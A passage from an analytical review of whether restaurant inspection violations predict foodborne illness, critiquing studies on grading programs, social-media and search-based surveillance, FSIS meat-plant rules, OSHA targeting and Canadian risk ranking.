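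The comparison group also includes some restaurants whose outbreaks went undetected, but they would hardly change its average score. Even if Tennessee had missed ten outbreaks for each one it found, the 490 missed over four years would have involved fewer than 4% of the state's restaurants.

Blaming the wrong restaurant distorts the comparison more. If investigators do so in three outbreaks out of ten, and the wrongly blamed restaurants have average records, a true gap of 3 points shrinks to 2.1. Outbreaks can also be easier to detect at some restaurants than at others. Wedding guests who fall ill after the same meal will notice, while people who ate at separate tables may never learn about one another. If restaurants that host large parties have better or worse records than the rest, this difference in detection alone will affect the comparison.

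The last inspection may also be out of date because the kitchen has changed since. In Tennessee, restaurants that scored below 60 gained 16 points on average by their next routine inspection. Some of that gain is probably chance, since a very low score is often followed by a more typical one, but some of it must reflect real repairs.

Researchers in Finland showed that the quality of the illness data matters. They compared the last routine inspection before an outbreak with random inspections of other establishments, separately for restaurants and for institutional caterers such as school kitchens. They found no significant differences among restaurants, but caterers with outbreaks had worse grades for order and cleanliness. More differences appeared when the researchers left out the outbreaks with the weakest evidence. Staff at a school or care home know who ate there, so investigators can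 trace an outbreak more reliably than at a restaurant. Conditions in these kitchens may also change less between inspections.

Restaurants can be linked to an outbreak even when their kitchens are not at fault. barfblog's *Pay attention to food sources* reproduces the summary of a study by Lee and Hedberg of a restaurant chain involved in a large *Salmonella* outbreak in Illinois. Among 106 of the chain's restaurants, the 23 linked to illnesses had no worse inspection results than the others. The cause was produce that had probably been contaminated before it reached the restaurants. Studies of other chains did find links between violations and illness. In one of them, the contaminated ingredient was served cooked, so safe handling could have made a difference.

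### Single violations and total scores

An inspection's total score may not show whether inspectors found critical violations. In Tennessee, none of the 12 most common violations was critical. Inspectors mostly cited dirty or badly maintained floors, walls and equipment. They cited at least one critical violation in 44% of inspections that scored above 80, and in 9,127 inspections that scored above 90. They cited none in 1,698 inspections that scored between 60 and 80.

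For this reason, the Tennessee result is weak evidence about a label like Chicago's, which ignores minor violations. Jones and colleagues did look at critical violations separately. The order of the most common ones was similar in outbreak restaurants and others, but inspectors had cited the top two, improper storage of toxic items and poor hand-washing or hygiene, more often in the two routine visits before an outbreak. Jones and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from so few outbreaks.

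Petran and colleagues (2012) compared Minnesota restaurants item by item and found significantly more violations at those with outbreaks, particularly for the food-handling environment and equipment, temperatures during preparation and storage, and hygienic work practices.

Because there were too few outbreaks, Appling and colleagues studied sporadic cases, which are illnesses not linked to an outbreak. Only 5–10% of *Salmonella* cases belong to an outbreak. Minnesota's health department asks people with a confirmed infection where they ate in the week before they fell ill. These interviews identified 154 visits to restaurants in Bloomington and neighbouring Richfield between 2010 and 2015. Appling and colleagues compared the results of the inspection nearest in time to each visit with those of 311 inspections from two surveys of the cities' restaurants.

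| Violation | Survey inspections | Restaurants that served a case | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-contact surfaces not clean or sanitised | 30.5% | 51.0% | 2.3 (1.6–3.5) |
| Hand-washing sinks without soap or towels | 21.5% | 42.2% | 2.7 (1.7–4.0) |
| Chemicals badly labelled, stored or used | 10.0% | 16.2% | 1.8 (1.0–3.1) |
| Cold food too warm | 21.0% | 25.3% | 1.3 (0.8–2.0) |
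| Hot food too cool | 8.0% | 7.1% | 0.9 (0.4–1.8) |
| Inadequate hand-washing | 5.8% | 7.1% | 1.3 (0.6–2.7) |
| Raw food not kept apart from ready-to-eat food | 13.8% | 3.2% | 0.2 (0.1–0.5) |

An odds ratio above 1 means the violation was more common at restaurants that served a case. The results for dirty surfaces and unstocked sinks are probably not due to chance, partly because both appeared separately in the 2010 and 2015 data. The last row is odd because restaurants that served a case broke the rule about keeping raw chicken away from salad much less often, even though this rule is a basic protection against *Salmonella*.

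The design may explain some of this. A patient who ate at three restaurants in a week adds three restaurants to the data, and at most one of them is likely to be the source. The infection may also have come from food eaten at home. Busy restaurants are more likely to have served a patient because they serve more people. Inspectors filled in a special form for the surveys, while the other results came from ordinary inspection reports, so the different forms may account for some of the differences in results. The inspection closest in date to a meal could also come after it.

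The temperature rows matter most for Chicago because temperature-related items make up more than half of the critical citations behind its label. Temperature-control violations had the strongest link to outbreaks in Seattle but no clear link to sporadic *Salmonella* in Minnesota. Both results could be right. Some bacteria cause outbreaks mainly when they multiply in warm food, and a large pot of badly cooled food can make many people ill at once. But someone could catch *Salmonella* from a dirty chopping board even if the refrigerator works properly.

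*Association Between Food Establishment Compliance and Foodborne Illnesses*, a 2025 dissertation from the University of Helsinki, uses several Finnish datasets. Businesses with outbreaks had worse results for monitoring employees' health and for checking that staff had passed a hygiene test. Inspectors also mentioned cleanliness problems more often in their written comments on these businesses.

The dissertation also compares regions. In the underlying analysis of about 119,000 inspections, areas with better average grades had fewer *Salmonella* infections, after adjusting for income and the share of people living in towns. They also had fewer *Campylobacter* infections, but that difference could be due to chance. Comparing regions includes the many infections that never become part of an outbreak, but it cannot show that the people who fell ill had eaten at the restaurants with poor grades.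 Some areas may also have stricter inspectors.

Single violations therefore seem to predict illness better than total scores, but which violations predict it differs from study to study. Some of these differences must be due to chance, since anyone who tests 15 violations unrelated to illness at the usual 5% level will more likely than not find at least one false link. Dirty equipment and poor hygiene come up often enough to be credible predictors, so a department could check first whether its label gives them enough weight.

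A 2026 review in the *Journal of Food Protection* by researchers in Minnesota and Helsinki covers much of this work. McDill (2026) reports in *Restaurant inspection data could help prevent foodborne illness and outbreaks* that the review found restaurants with outbreaks often had earlier violations related to sanitation, hand-washing and cross-contamination. Henderson (2026), in *Better Use of Restaurant Inspection Data Could Help Prevent Foodborne Illness Outbreaks*, summarizes the review more cautiously, saying that the findings vary and that the most useful comparisons concern specific pathogens.

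The review also recommends comparing restaurants that received the same contaminated ingredient, as Lee and Hedberg did. Because every kitchen starts with the same hazard, a difference in illness is more likely to reflect how staff handled the food. The reviewers want health agencies to link inspection and illness records routinely, but some agencies still use paper forms, and different versions of the food code make results hard to combine.

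### Does illness fall when records improve?

Public restaurant grading programs offer the best chance to test whether recorded violations track illness, because they often improve inspection results across a whole city at once. In 2010, New York City began converting inspection points into grades of A, B or C, which restaurants had to post in the window. In the next three years, 35% more restaurants earned an A than in the three years before.

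*Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections, New York, New York, USA* (Firestone and Hedberg, 2018) compared laboratory-confirmed infections in New York City with those in the rest of the state from 1994 to 2015. After grading began, the city's *Salmonella* rate fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state (95% interval about 2% to 8%).

| Confirmed *Salmonella* infections per 100,000 people | 2010 | 2015 |
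|---|---|---|
| New York City | 15.9 | 10.7 |
| Rest of the state | 12.9 | 11.7 |

Over five years, a relative fall of 5.3% a year adds up to about 24%, but the estimate depends heavily on the comparison group. Firestone and Hedberg also looked at the surrounding counties, which had no letter grades. Compared with the years just before grading, infections fell by 8.8% a year in the city and 7.5% a year in those counties, so the city's extra reduction after five years is only about 7%. Henderson's summary of the 2026 review mentions that the rest of the state saw no similar trend, but the counties nearest the city did.

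Firestone and Hedberg suggest that people in nearby counties also benefited from cleaner kitchens in the city. About 550,000 people commute into Manhattan from outside the city, and the health department records infections by where the patient lives. If Firestone and Hedberg are right, the 7% is too low. But a change in the region's food supply would produce the same pattern, and then most of the 24% would have nothing to do with restaurant grades. The data do not show whether the patients had eaten in restaurants, so neither explanation can be ruled out.

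Even if grading did reduce illness, fewer violations might not be the whole reason. The city also changed how often it inspected restaurants, exposed them to higher fines and offered more training. Customers may also have moved to restaurants with better grades. In one survey, 81% of adults in the city had seen the grades, and 88% of those took them into account when choosing where to eat. If diners move from C restaurants to A restaurants, fewer people may fall ill without any kitchen getting safer, which would break Prentice's last condition.

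The city had used a point system since 2005 without posting grades, and the decline in infections slowed after the scoring began. Firestone and Hedberg conclude that scoring restaurants did not reduce illness on its own. But in 2006 the city also required laboratories to report cases electronically, which probably increased the number of known cases and may have hidden an improvement.

### The Los Angeles claim

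Los Angeles County introduced restaurant grade cards in January 1998. Jin and Leslie (2003) estimated that the cards cut hospitalisations for foodborne illness by 20%, and found that inspection scores rose. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, count nearly 30 jurisdictions that have adopted restaurant grading since then. In 61% of the policy debates they identified, somebody cited Jin and Leslie's illness result in favour of grading.

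Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. To allow for other changes in hospital use, they also included digestive illnesses that do not come from food, such as ulcers. The idea behind the calculation is

effect of grading = (*F*<sub>LA</sub> − *F*<sub>CA</sub>) − (*D*<sub>LA</sub> − *D*<sub>CA</sub>)

where *F* is the change in hospitalisations for foodborne illness after January 1998, *D* is the change for other digestive illnesses, and CA means California outside Los Angeles. This works only if the gap between foodborne and other digestive illness would have changed by the same amount in both places without the grade cards.

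Ho and colleagues collected hospital data from 1983 to 2009 and found that much of the fall in hospitalisations after restaurant grading began was a return to normal. The largest *Salmonella* outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before grading, and hospitalisations in Los Angeles had peaked around 1994.

Suppose hospitalisations fall from 4 to 3 per 100,000 people in both Los Angeles and a neighbouring county as an outbreak fades, while they stay at 3 in the north of the state, where there was no outbreak. Grading would seem to have cut hospitalisations by 25% if we compared Los Angeles with the north, but to have had no effect if we compared it with the neighbouring county.

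Ho and colleagues tested this by applying Jin and Leslie's method to Southern California counties that had not changed their grading policies. They found nearly the same effect there, so the effect reflected something other than grade cards. They also found a problem in the statistical model, which assumed that foodborne and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. When they allowed the trends to differ, the effect of grading disappeared. Jin and Leslie defended their result with additional tests, but Ho and colleagues replied that these still relied on data from 1995 to 1999, which left out the 1994 peak.

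Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the finding that inspection scores rose in Los Angeles, so there is evidence of better records there but no reliable evidence of less illness. This could mean that recorded violations are a poor surrogate for illness, or that grading prevented a modest amount of illness that hospital data are too noisy to show.

Hospitalisation numbers fluctuate so much that even a 20% reduction would be hard to detect. Ho and colleagues found this when they planned a randomised trial of restaurant grading in Seattle and King County, for which they had hoped to use hospitalisations as a main outcome. Suppose a county of two million people has 3 such hospitalisations a year per 100,000 and introduces grading in half of its area. A 20% reduction would mean 24 hospitalisations a year in that half and 30 in the other, but chance alone often produces a difference of seven.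 The county would need to run the trial for about 12 years to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

The Helsinki dissertation estimates that *Campylobacter* and *Salmonella* infections caught in Finland would fall by 12% if every food-control unit in the country reached the compliance levels of the better half. This estimate assumes that the link between grades and infections is causal, so it is not evidence that compliance is a good surrogate for illness, only an indication of how many infections better compliance could prevent if it is.

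### How surveillance changes the illness record

Outbreak counts depend on detection as much as citation counts do:

reported outbreaks = actual outbreaks × share detected

A city that detects 25% of its 20 outbreaks reports 5, so it looks safer than a city that detects 60% of its 10 outbreaks and reports 6. Most detected restaurant outbreaks are found through customer complaints, so the share detected depends on how a health department handles complaints.

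In *Foodborne Illness Complaint Systems Detect, and Restaurant Inspection Programs Prevent…*, Kim, Edmundson and Hedberg (2024) tried to separate prevention from detection. They asked local agencies how they handled complaints and whether they graded restaurants, then matched the answers to restaurant outbreaks in a national database for 2016–2018. Their analysis covers 70 agencies with a complaint system and adjusts for the number of food establishments.

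| Agency's practice | Reported outbreaks, relative to agencies without it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Central database of complaints | 2.03 | 1.06–3.91 |
| Asking callers what else they had eaten | 2.50 | 0.43–14.7 |
| Letter grades | 0.074 | Printed as 0.186–0.295 |
| Numerical scores | 2.92 | 1.33–6.38 |
| Results posted at the restaurant | 1.20 | 0.50–2.86 |
| Results posted online | 0.76 | 0.30–1.93 |

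Agencies with a central complaint database reported twice as many outbreaks as agencies without one. The difference probably reflects better detection rather than more illness, since staff with all the complaints in one place can spot several about the same restaurant. In the same analysis, an increase of 100 complaints a year was associated with about 10% more reported outbreaks.

The letter-grade result contains an error, because the printed interval excludes the estimate of 0.074 and an interval of this kind must include it. The standard error that Kim and colleagues report implies an interval from about 0.019 to 0.29, so the printed lower limit is probably missing a zero and should be 0.0186.

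The ratio with the misprint corrected is hard to believe. It would mean that agencies with letter grades report 93% fewer outbreaks, a far larger reduction than New York's in *Salmonella*, even on the most favourable comparison. Agencies with numerical scores reported nearly three times as many outbreaks. Kim and colleagues suggest that customers find scores harder to interpret than letters. That might explain why scores help less, but not why agencies that use them would have more outbreaks. Both results seem more likely to come from differences between a small number of agencies.

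The sample adds to the doubt because only 17.7% of agencies answered the original survey, and 55% of those answered the follow-up. Kim and colleagues also assumed that every jurisdiction has outbreaks each year, so their model does not allow a count of zero. It therefore cannot use data from agencies that reported no outbreaks, which could have very safe restaurants or very weak detection.

Adjusting for detection may also change which programs seem to work. An earlier paper from the same research group, *Foodborne Outbreak Rates Associated with Restaurant Inspection Grading and Posting* (2022), reported 0.29 outbreaks per 1,000 establishments where agencies posted results at the restaurant, 0.7 where they posted them online and 1.0 where they did not disclose them. In the 2024 analysis, posting at the restaurant was no longer clearly linked to fewer outbreaks. That analysis included fewer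 agencies and adjusted for letter grades, which often accompany posting, so the adjustment for complaint systems may not be the only reason for the change.

*Inspection Practices and Outbreak Rates*, from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, also reports that communities with more complaints about foodborne illness record more restaurant outbreaks. A poor grade in the window might prompt customers to report a stomach upset they would otherwise have ignored. Restaurants with bad records would then have more known outbreaks even if they caused no more illness than others.

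National reporting rules also change. According to *Tracking Illnesses Caused by Four Foodborne Pathogens Over Four Decades*, published in October 2026, states in the main federal surveillance network no longer have to report all their cases. Reporting became voluntary in 2024 for *Campylobacter* cases without a laboratory culture, and in 2025 for all *Campylobacter* and *Listeria* infections. A fall in these national figures after 2024 could therefore come from missing reports.

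Some researchers avoid illness counts for these reasons. *Relationship between food safety and critical violations on restaurant inspections* (2020) compares critical violations with harmful bacteria in food, because reliable estimates of illness are not available. Testing food does not depend on whether a customer sees a doctor or files a complaint. These tests can show whether a violation is associated with contamination, but not how many people fall ill.

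## Choosing a label closer to harm

Because violations are not consistently linked to illness, several agencies have tried to decide where to inspect using data more closely tied to harm, such as customers' reports of illness, pathogens found in food or injuries at work.

An agency can use such a record as a trigger to send an inspector to one restaurant, or as the label that a model learns to predict for every restaurant. The restaurant programs described here used triggers. Errors spread further when the record is used as a label. If customers wrongly blame ten Thai restaurants, a trigger sends inspectors to those ten, but a model trained on those records may give every Thai restaurant a higher risk score.

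### Reports from the public

In March 2013 Chicago's health department and its partners launched Foodborne Chicago, which looked for people who tweeted about food poisoning. *Health Department Use of Social Media to Identify Foodborne Illness* (Harris, Mansour and colleagues, 2014) describes its first ten months. An algorithm picked out 2,241 tweets from the Chicago area that contained the words "food poisoning". Staff read them, found 270 that described a specific case, and replied with a link to a complaint form. The project received 193 forms, some from people who had found the website on their own, and inspectors visited 133 of the restaurants.

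| Result of the visit | Foodborne Chicago (133 visits) | Other complaints (1,808 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one critical violation | 20.3% | 16.4% |
| At least one serious violation | 21.8% | 27.8% |
| At least one of either kind | 37.6% | 37.2% |
| Food at the wrong temperature (critical) | 13.5% | 8.2% |
| Inadequate pest control (serious) | 6.0% | 14.3% |

The gap in critical violations is 3.9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points, so it may be due to chance. The difference in pest violations is much less likely to be due to chance. Other complaints can be about rats or dirty floors as well as illness, which may be why the visits they prompted turned up more pests.

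Neither group did much worse than the routine inspections in Chicago's training data, 14.1% of which found a critical violation. A report of illness therefore seems to be a weak guide to what an inspector will find. It may still be a good guide to illness, because the contaminated food may be gone before the inspector arrives.

The main advantage of these reports is that they include people who never see a doctor. Only 19 of the 193 forms mentioned medical care, so the usual surveillance would probably have missed most of the others. The main disadvantage is their small number. With only 193 forms in ten months for more than 15,000 food establishments, nearly every establishment would have a label of zero, whether it was safe or not.

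### The nEmesis trial in Las Vegas

Unlike Foodborne Chicago, which waited for people to name a restaurant, a system called nEmesis inferred the restaurant from their location. In *Deploying nEmesis*, Sadilek, Kautz and colleagues (2017) describe how the software collected tweets that carried a location and matched each one sent within 50 metres of a food business to the nearest one. It followed the sender's tweets for the next five days, including those from outside Las Vegas, since most of the city's diners are tourists. A language model then scored each tweet for signs of food poisoning. Words such as "stomach" and "nausea" raised the score, while phrases such as "tired of" lowered it.

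On a typical day the system matched about 600 people to a food business and found 12 tweets that strongly suggested illness. If someone had tweeted from several restaurants, the software counted the illness against all of them and relied on other customers' tweets to identify the source. The training labels were also uncertain, since the five people who judged each tweet agreed with a kappa of only 0.6.

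The Southern Nevada Health District tested the system from January to March 2015. Whenever nEmesis flagged a restaurant, an inspector visited that restaurant and a similar one nearby, without knowing which one had been flagged. This design is much stronger than Foodborne Chicago's comparison because the same inspector visited both restaurants.

The flagged restaurants received an average of nine demerits and the others six, a gap that chance would produce only about 2% of the time. Eleven flagged restaurants and seven others got a grade of C or worse. With about 70 restaurants in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance. Eleven is 57% more than seven, though Sadilek and colleagues report a 64% improvement.

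They then estimated how many illnesses the system had prevented, using the average size of a reported outbreak:

(11 − 7) × 17.8 people per outbreak = 71 illnesses

(11 − 7) × 1.1 hospitalisations per outbreak = 4.4 hospitalisations

This calculation assumes that every additional bad grade prevented an outbreak. The Tennessee and Seattle figures combined give about one reported outbreak a year per 380 restaurants with poor scores. At that rate, four such restaurants would cause about 0.01 reported outbreaks a year, or 0.2 illnesses. The true number must be higher because health departments miss most outbreaks, but nothing in the trial supports a figure of 71.

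Sadilek and colleagues extend the estimate to 9,126 illnesses a year in Las Vegas, which would be about 513 outbreaks of average size. The federal surveillance that Cai and Tsai cite counted about 270 restaurant outbreaks a year across all the places that took part. The estimate of illness prevented is a count of bad grades multiplied by a constant, so it cannot show whether finding violations prevents illness.

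The only direct evidence on illness is that the district investigated five suspected cases of foodborne illness during the trial, compared with 11 in the same months a year earlier and an average of 7.3 over seven years. If the true average had stayed at 7.3, chance alone would produce five or fewer about a quarter of the time. Southern Nevada Health District's *Social Media Foodborne Illness Surveillance* (2016) reports that the district could not determine whether the fall was statistically significant, and that the system missed non-English tweets and all posts on other platforms.

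The trial found hazards that a model trained on inspection records would probably miss. The system flagged a seafood business that had no permit, and therefore no inspection history. At another restaurant, an inspector found someone handling food while ill, a hazard that Chicago's inspectors almost never cited.

### Which restaurants customers blame

Public reports depend on whom customers suspect. Daniel Ho and Kristen Altenburger found more complaints about Asian restaurants than about other restaurants with the same inspection score. According to Stanford Lawyer, they matched over 77,000 inspections in New York City to telephone complaints of food poisoning, and over 13,000 in Seattle and King County to 152,000 Yelp reviews. Kannan and colleagues mention similar findings when explaining why Chicago trained its model only on routine inspections.

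This comparison uses the inspection score to measure how safe a restaurant is, which is the assumption a department doubts when it looks for another label. Customers might be right to complain more about restaurants serving some cuisines if inspectors overlooked real hazards there. If inspectors were harsher towards Asian restaurants, the comparison would understate the customers' bias.

Much of the gap is probably prejudice. Customers see the dining room, while most of the risk comes from the kitchen. Symptoms often take days to appear, yet people tend to blame their last meal, so preconceptions can easily influence their judgment. Some reviewers state theirs openly. One wrote, "I expect all restaurants in Chinatown to be dirty."

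Removing cuisine from a model trained on complaints would not remove the bias, because other inputs, such as the words in reviews, can reveal a restaurant's cuisine. *When Algorithms Import Private Bias into Public Enforcement* (Altenburger and Ho) examines a subtler method. The analyst includes cuisine during training, so that other inputs don't absorb its effect, and then gives every restaurant the same average value for cuisine when calculating scores.

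This works poorly when the groups have very different characteristics. Suppose only Vietnamese restaurants have reviews that mention "pho". The model then can't learn from other restaurants how the word relates to hygiene, so it has to extrapolate. Altenburger and Ho find that common machine-learning methods make this problem worse.

### What reviews add

The best-known study of restaurant reviews reported that a model using Yelp reviews predicted inspection results in Seattle and King County with 82% accuracy, compared with 72% for a model using inspection history alone. Altenburger and Ho (2019) re-analysed the study in *Is Yelp Actually Cleaning Up the Restaurant Industry?*, and Food Safety Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence and Food Safety* describes their findings.

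The original researchers had reduced about 13,000 inspections to 612 by keeping only very good and very bad results, which made prediction much easier. A programming mistake also selected the same clean restaurants repeatedly, so the model could recognise them by words specific to those restaurants, such as the name of a cuisine. Once the mistake was corrected, reviews predicted results less well than inspection history did. In the full data, reviews added no information beyond what the health department already had.

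In *Supplementing Public Health Inspection via Social Media*, Schomberg, Haimson and colleagues (2016) report better results from a simpler model. They chose keywords such as "roach" and "vomiting", and their model identified 91% of the San Francisco restaurants with poor scores. Only 29% of the restaurants it flagged had poor scores, because poor scores are uncommon.

The researchers had developed the model on Chinese restaurants, which had more violations on record than others, so some of its keywords may have suited that cuisine better. The model also did worse in New York City, where it found 74% of the restaurants with poor scores but wrongly flagged 46% of the others. The paper reports that 25% of the flagged restaurants there had poor scores, but with poor scores at 12% of restaurants, the other published figures imply only about 18%.

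Reviews may be more useful for particular hazards than for total scores. *Consumer Reviews and Regulation* (2024) analyses New York City inspections from 2010 to 2016 violation by violation. It avoids total scores because many fall just below the point at which a restaurant would get a worse grade, which suggests that inspectors adjust them. Reviews were informative about pests and food temperature, which customers can notice, but much less so about workers' hygiene and building maintenance. Reviews therefore reveal little about many of the practices that spread norovirus.

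Only 61.3% of the restaurants in that study were on Yelp, with Manhattan overrepresented and the Bronx underrepresented. In King County, reviews were concentrated in Seattle. A department that treats a lack of bad reviews as a sign of safety will therefore neglect areas where few people write reviews.

Food Safety Magazine also argues that inspectors might do more good in those areas. A restaurant that loses customers after a bad review already has a reason to clean up, whereas one without reviews may have only inspections to worry about. Competitors could also sabotage a restaurant by posting false reviews about food poisoning to trigger an inspection.

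### Search and location data

*Machine-learned epidemiology* (Sadilek, Caty and colleagues, 2018) describes FINDER, a Google system that did not rely on complaints. It combined web searches with the locations of users who had agreed to share them. It first identified searches that suggested food poisoning, using the words people typed, the search results and the pages they opened. It then calculated the share of each restaurant's visitors who later made such a search.

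Using a share prevents a busy restaurant from looking dangerous merely because it has many customers, but chance still produces false alarms. Suppose 1 in 200 people make such a search within a few days regardless of where they eat. A restaurant's 400 tracked visitors would then make two searches on average, so six would look alarming. In a city with 5,000 restaurants of that size, about 80 would have six or more by chance.

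Every morning, health departments in Las Vegas and Chicago received a list of restaurants that FINDER had flagged. They sent inspectors who did not know whether FINDER had prompted a visit. The trials ran from May to August 2016 in Las Vegas and from November 2016 to March 2017 in Chicago.

| | FINDER | All other inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 132 | 10,786 |
| Inspectors judged the restaurant unsafe | 69 (52.3%) | 2,662 (24.7%) |
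| Odds of an unsafe result | 69 / 63 = 1.10 | 2,662 / 8,124 = 0.33 |

Sadilek and colleagues write that restaurants flagged by FINDER were 3.1 times as likely to be unsafe, but that figure is an odds ratio. Dividing the odds in the table gives 3.3, and adjusting for the city and the restaurant's official risk level lowers this to 3.06. In everyday language, "times as likely" means the ratio of the percentages, 52.3 / 24.7, or about 2.1. The two ratios are close only when the result is rare.

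At the ordinary rate of 24.7%, inspectors would have found about 33 unsafe restaurants in 132 visits. Using FINDER's lists, they found 69, about 36 more.

FINDER's advantage over complaints was smaller. Inspectors in Chicago judged 52.1% of the restaurants identified by FINDER to be unsafe, about 1.3 times the rate of 39.4% for those inspected after a complaint. Among establishments in the city's high-risk class, which includes most restaurants, the figures were 47.4% and 39.4%, a difference that chance could explain.

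Although FINDER starts from signs of illness, its trial used recorded violations. "Unsafe" meant that the inspector found a serious violation. No one confirmed with laboratory tests that customers had food poisoning, or compared later illness at the restaurants FINDER flagged with illness elsewhere. Suppose FINDER correctly flagged a restaurant where a sick cook had infected customers, but the cook was at home on the day of the inspection and the inspector found no serious violation. The trial would count this as a failure. It would also count a success whenever FINDER flagged a restaurant that had made no one ill and the inspector happened to find an unrelated serious violation.

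FINDER attributed 38% of illnesses to a restaurant other than the last one the person had visited. Sadilek and colleagues suggest that customers therefore often complain about the wrong place. This is plausible, but the same caution applies, because nobody checked FINDER's attributions against confirmed cases.

FINDER covers far more diners than a complaint form, but leaves out people who don't use Google or share their location. Stanford Lawyer warns that this could move inspectors towards wealthier areas. Detection is also unavoidably delayed because symptoms take time to appear and the system needs several searches before a restaurant stands out. By then, some customers have already fallen ill, though an inspection may still stop the outbreak from growing.

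Sadilek and colleagues recommend FINDER as a supplement to routine inspections. It missed some restaurants whose violations were found through complaints, partly because the departments had time for so few FINDER visits. Using FINDER to choose the dates of inspections that the law already requires would require few extra resources.

### Meat plants and pathogen findings

The US Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), which inspects meat and poultry plants, also tests their products for pathogens, so it can check which rules plants tend to break before a test finds a pathogen. It calls the rules it selects on this basis "public health regulations".

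FSIS's *FY2025 Public Health Regulations* (2024) explains the selection. The agency began with 185 rules related to keeping production under control. For each rule, it compared the rate at which inspectors found breaches in the 90 days before a positive test for *Salmonella*, *E. coli*, *Listeria* or *Campylobacter* with the rate at plants without positive tests. It repeated the comparison for enforcement actions.

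Sixty-seven rules met all three criteria for the list: inspectors had checked the rule more than 30 times, the odds of a breach were at least three times as high before an event, and the difference was statistically significant. Before a *Salmonella* finding, for example, 12% of checks on grounds and pest control found a breach, compared with 3% at plants with no positive tests.

FSIS then calculates each plant's breach rate across these rules over 90 days. The threshold for closer attention comes from past rates:

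threshold = exp(mean of log rates + 2 × standard deviation of log rates)

The threshold calculation excludes plants with a rate of zero and uses a logarithm to keep a few very high rates from dominating. For the year from October 2024, the threshold was 3.50% for plants that only process meat and 6.02% for those that also slaughter animals. On data from January to March 2024, 65 of 5,620 plants exceeded their threshold. Exceeding it can lead to a review of a plant's entire food-safety system.

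This method keeps recorded violations in the label but uses pathogen tests to determine which ones count. A positive test is closer to illness than a violation is, but it does not show that anyone ate the contaminated meat undercooked and fell ill. FSIS cautions that a correlation does not necessarily mean higher risk.

Some of the comparisons rely on very few plants. Only three turkey plants had a positive *Salmonella* test on whole or cut turkey, yet 14 rules passed the statistical test for that product. For *Campylobacter* in whole chicken, 208 of 213 plants had a positive test, leaving only five for comparison. Several of these rules also passed in larger comparisons, but FSIS made up to 3,700 comparisons (185 rules for 20 kinds of event), so some probably passed by chance. The statistical test also treats repeated checks at one plant as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger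 than it is.

Enforcement actions raise a different problem. FSIS takes them because inspectors have found sanitation or safety breaches, so the breaches naturally come first. A rule that qualifies only because breaches of it precede enforcement may reflect inspectors' decisions more than contamination. A health department that copied this method should use only outcomes that do not depend on the inspection record.

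The list also changes from year to year. Of the 63 rules on the previous list, 13 dropped out. Some may have become less important, but a link that disappears after a year may never have been real. Averaging several years of data would produce a more stable list.

In 2008 FSIS asked for an independent review of its approach to ranking plants, which led to the Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Use of Process Control Indicators* (2009). According to FSIS's *2010 Public Health Decision Criteria Report* (2010), the reviewers agreed with the overall technical approach of using decision criteria to pick plants for extra inspection, but asked the agency to refine its terminology. Their support therefore doesn't extend to any of the 67 rules that FSIS chose 15 years later.

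The next list shows how much such a system depends on data handling. FSIS's *Constituent Update* (2025) announced new rules for the year from October 2025, with four categories of plant instead of two. Before the rules took effect, the agency found inconsistencies in the data behind the thresholds. According to FSIS's *Constituent Update* (2026), it kept using the old list until it had corrected them. The revised list applied from February to September 2026. The list in use since then is unconfirmed as of December 2026.

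Restaurants would be harder to study this way. Inspectors visit meat plants often, so 90 days usually provide many records. A restaurant with two visits a year has only about an even chance of a visit in any 90-day period. Few health departments test restaurant food routinely, so most would have to rely on outbreaks, and the number they know of depends on how well they look.

### Workplace injuries

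In workplace safety, injuries themselves can be the label, because many US employers must record them. For years the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used these records to list workplaces with high injury rates. It often had too few inspectors to visit them all, so it chose some at random.

Matthew Johnson, David Levine and Michael Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used this random selection to measure the effect of inspections. On average, each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%. They then estimated what would have happened if OSHA had chosen workplaces with a machine-learning model.

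One model predicted how many injuries an inspection would prevent, which is the ideal target. Choosing workplaces by this prediction would have prevented more than twice as many injuries as OSHA's own method did. Choosing the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have done almost as well.

Ranking by risk was therefore nearly enough for OSHA, but it may not be for restaurants, where some hazards, such as a sick cook, last only a few days.

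The choice between a rate and a count as the label also matters. Suppose the expected number of injuries over five years is four at a workshop with 20 employees and 80 at a warehouse with 1,000. The workshop has the higher rate, at 20 injuries per 100 employees against 8. But an inspection that prevents 9% of injuries would prevent 0.36 at the workshop and 7.2 at the warehouse.

Injury records have their own errors because employers write them. An employer who records every injury looks more dangerous than one who hides them, and using the records to choose inspections gives employers another reason to hide injuries. An agency could reduce this problem by checking some records against workers' compensation claims. The figures are also at least several months old by the time an agency has collected a full year of them.

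### Canada's use of disease burden

The Canadian Food Inspection Agency ranks food plants partly by the illness associated with the foods they make. Its Establishment-based Risk Assessment model measures that illness in disability-adjusted life years, or years of healthy life lost to illness, disability and early death. The unit gives more weight to a disease that kills people than to one that causes a day of vomiting.

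Suppose cooked ham causes the country to lose 200 years of healthy life annually, and one plant makes 2% of it. The plant's starting value is 4 years. If experts judge that its safety measures halve the risk, its score falls to 2. A biscuit factory that makes 30% of a product responsible for 2 lost years has a starting value of 0.6. The ham plant ranks higher, even though it makes a much smaller share of its product and even if the biscuit factory has more violations.

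Canada's model adjusts the starting value based on what a plant makes, how it controls hazards and how well it has complied with the rules. Experts supplied many of the weights. The model includes the amount of food and the severity of illness, which Chicago's label ignores, and it can score a new plant before its first inspection.

The method's weakness is that it measures disease burden by food rather than by plant, so two ham plants of the same size start with the same value and only the adjustments separate them. The ranking is also hard to test, because investigators can trace few illnesses to a single plant. For restaurants, the method would at least distinguish a large kitchen that serves hospital patients from a small café that sells packaged snacks.

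### Combining violations with evidence of harm

A health department can still use its inspection records to make the label. It can weight each violation by how much harm it seems to cause and add up the weights.

Many departments already use weights chosen by experts. Southern Nevada gives five demerits for a critical violation, such as a worker who doesn't wash their hands between handling raw and ready-to-eat food, and three for a major one, such as a hand-washing sink without soap. The weights depend on how likely each type of violation is to cause illness directly.

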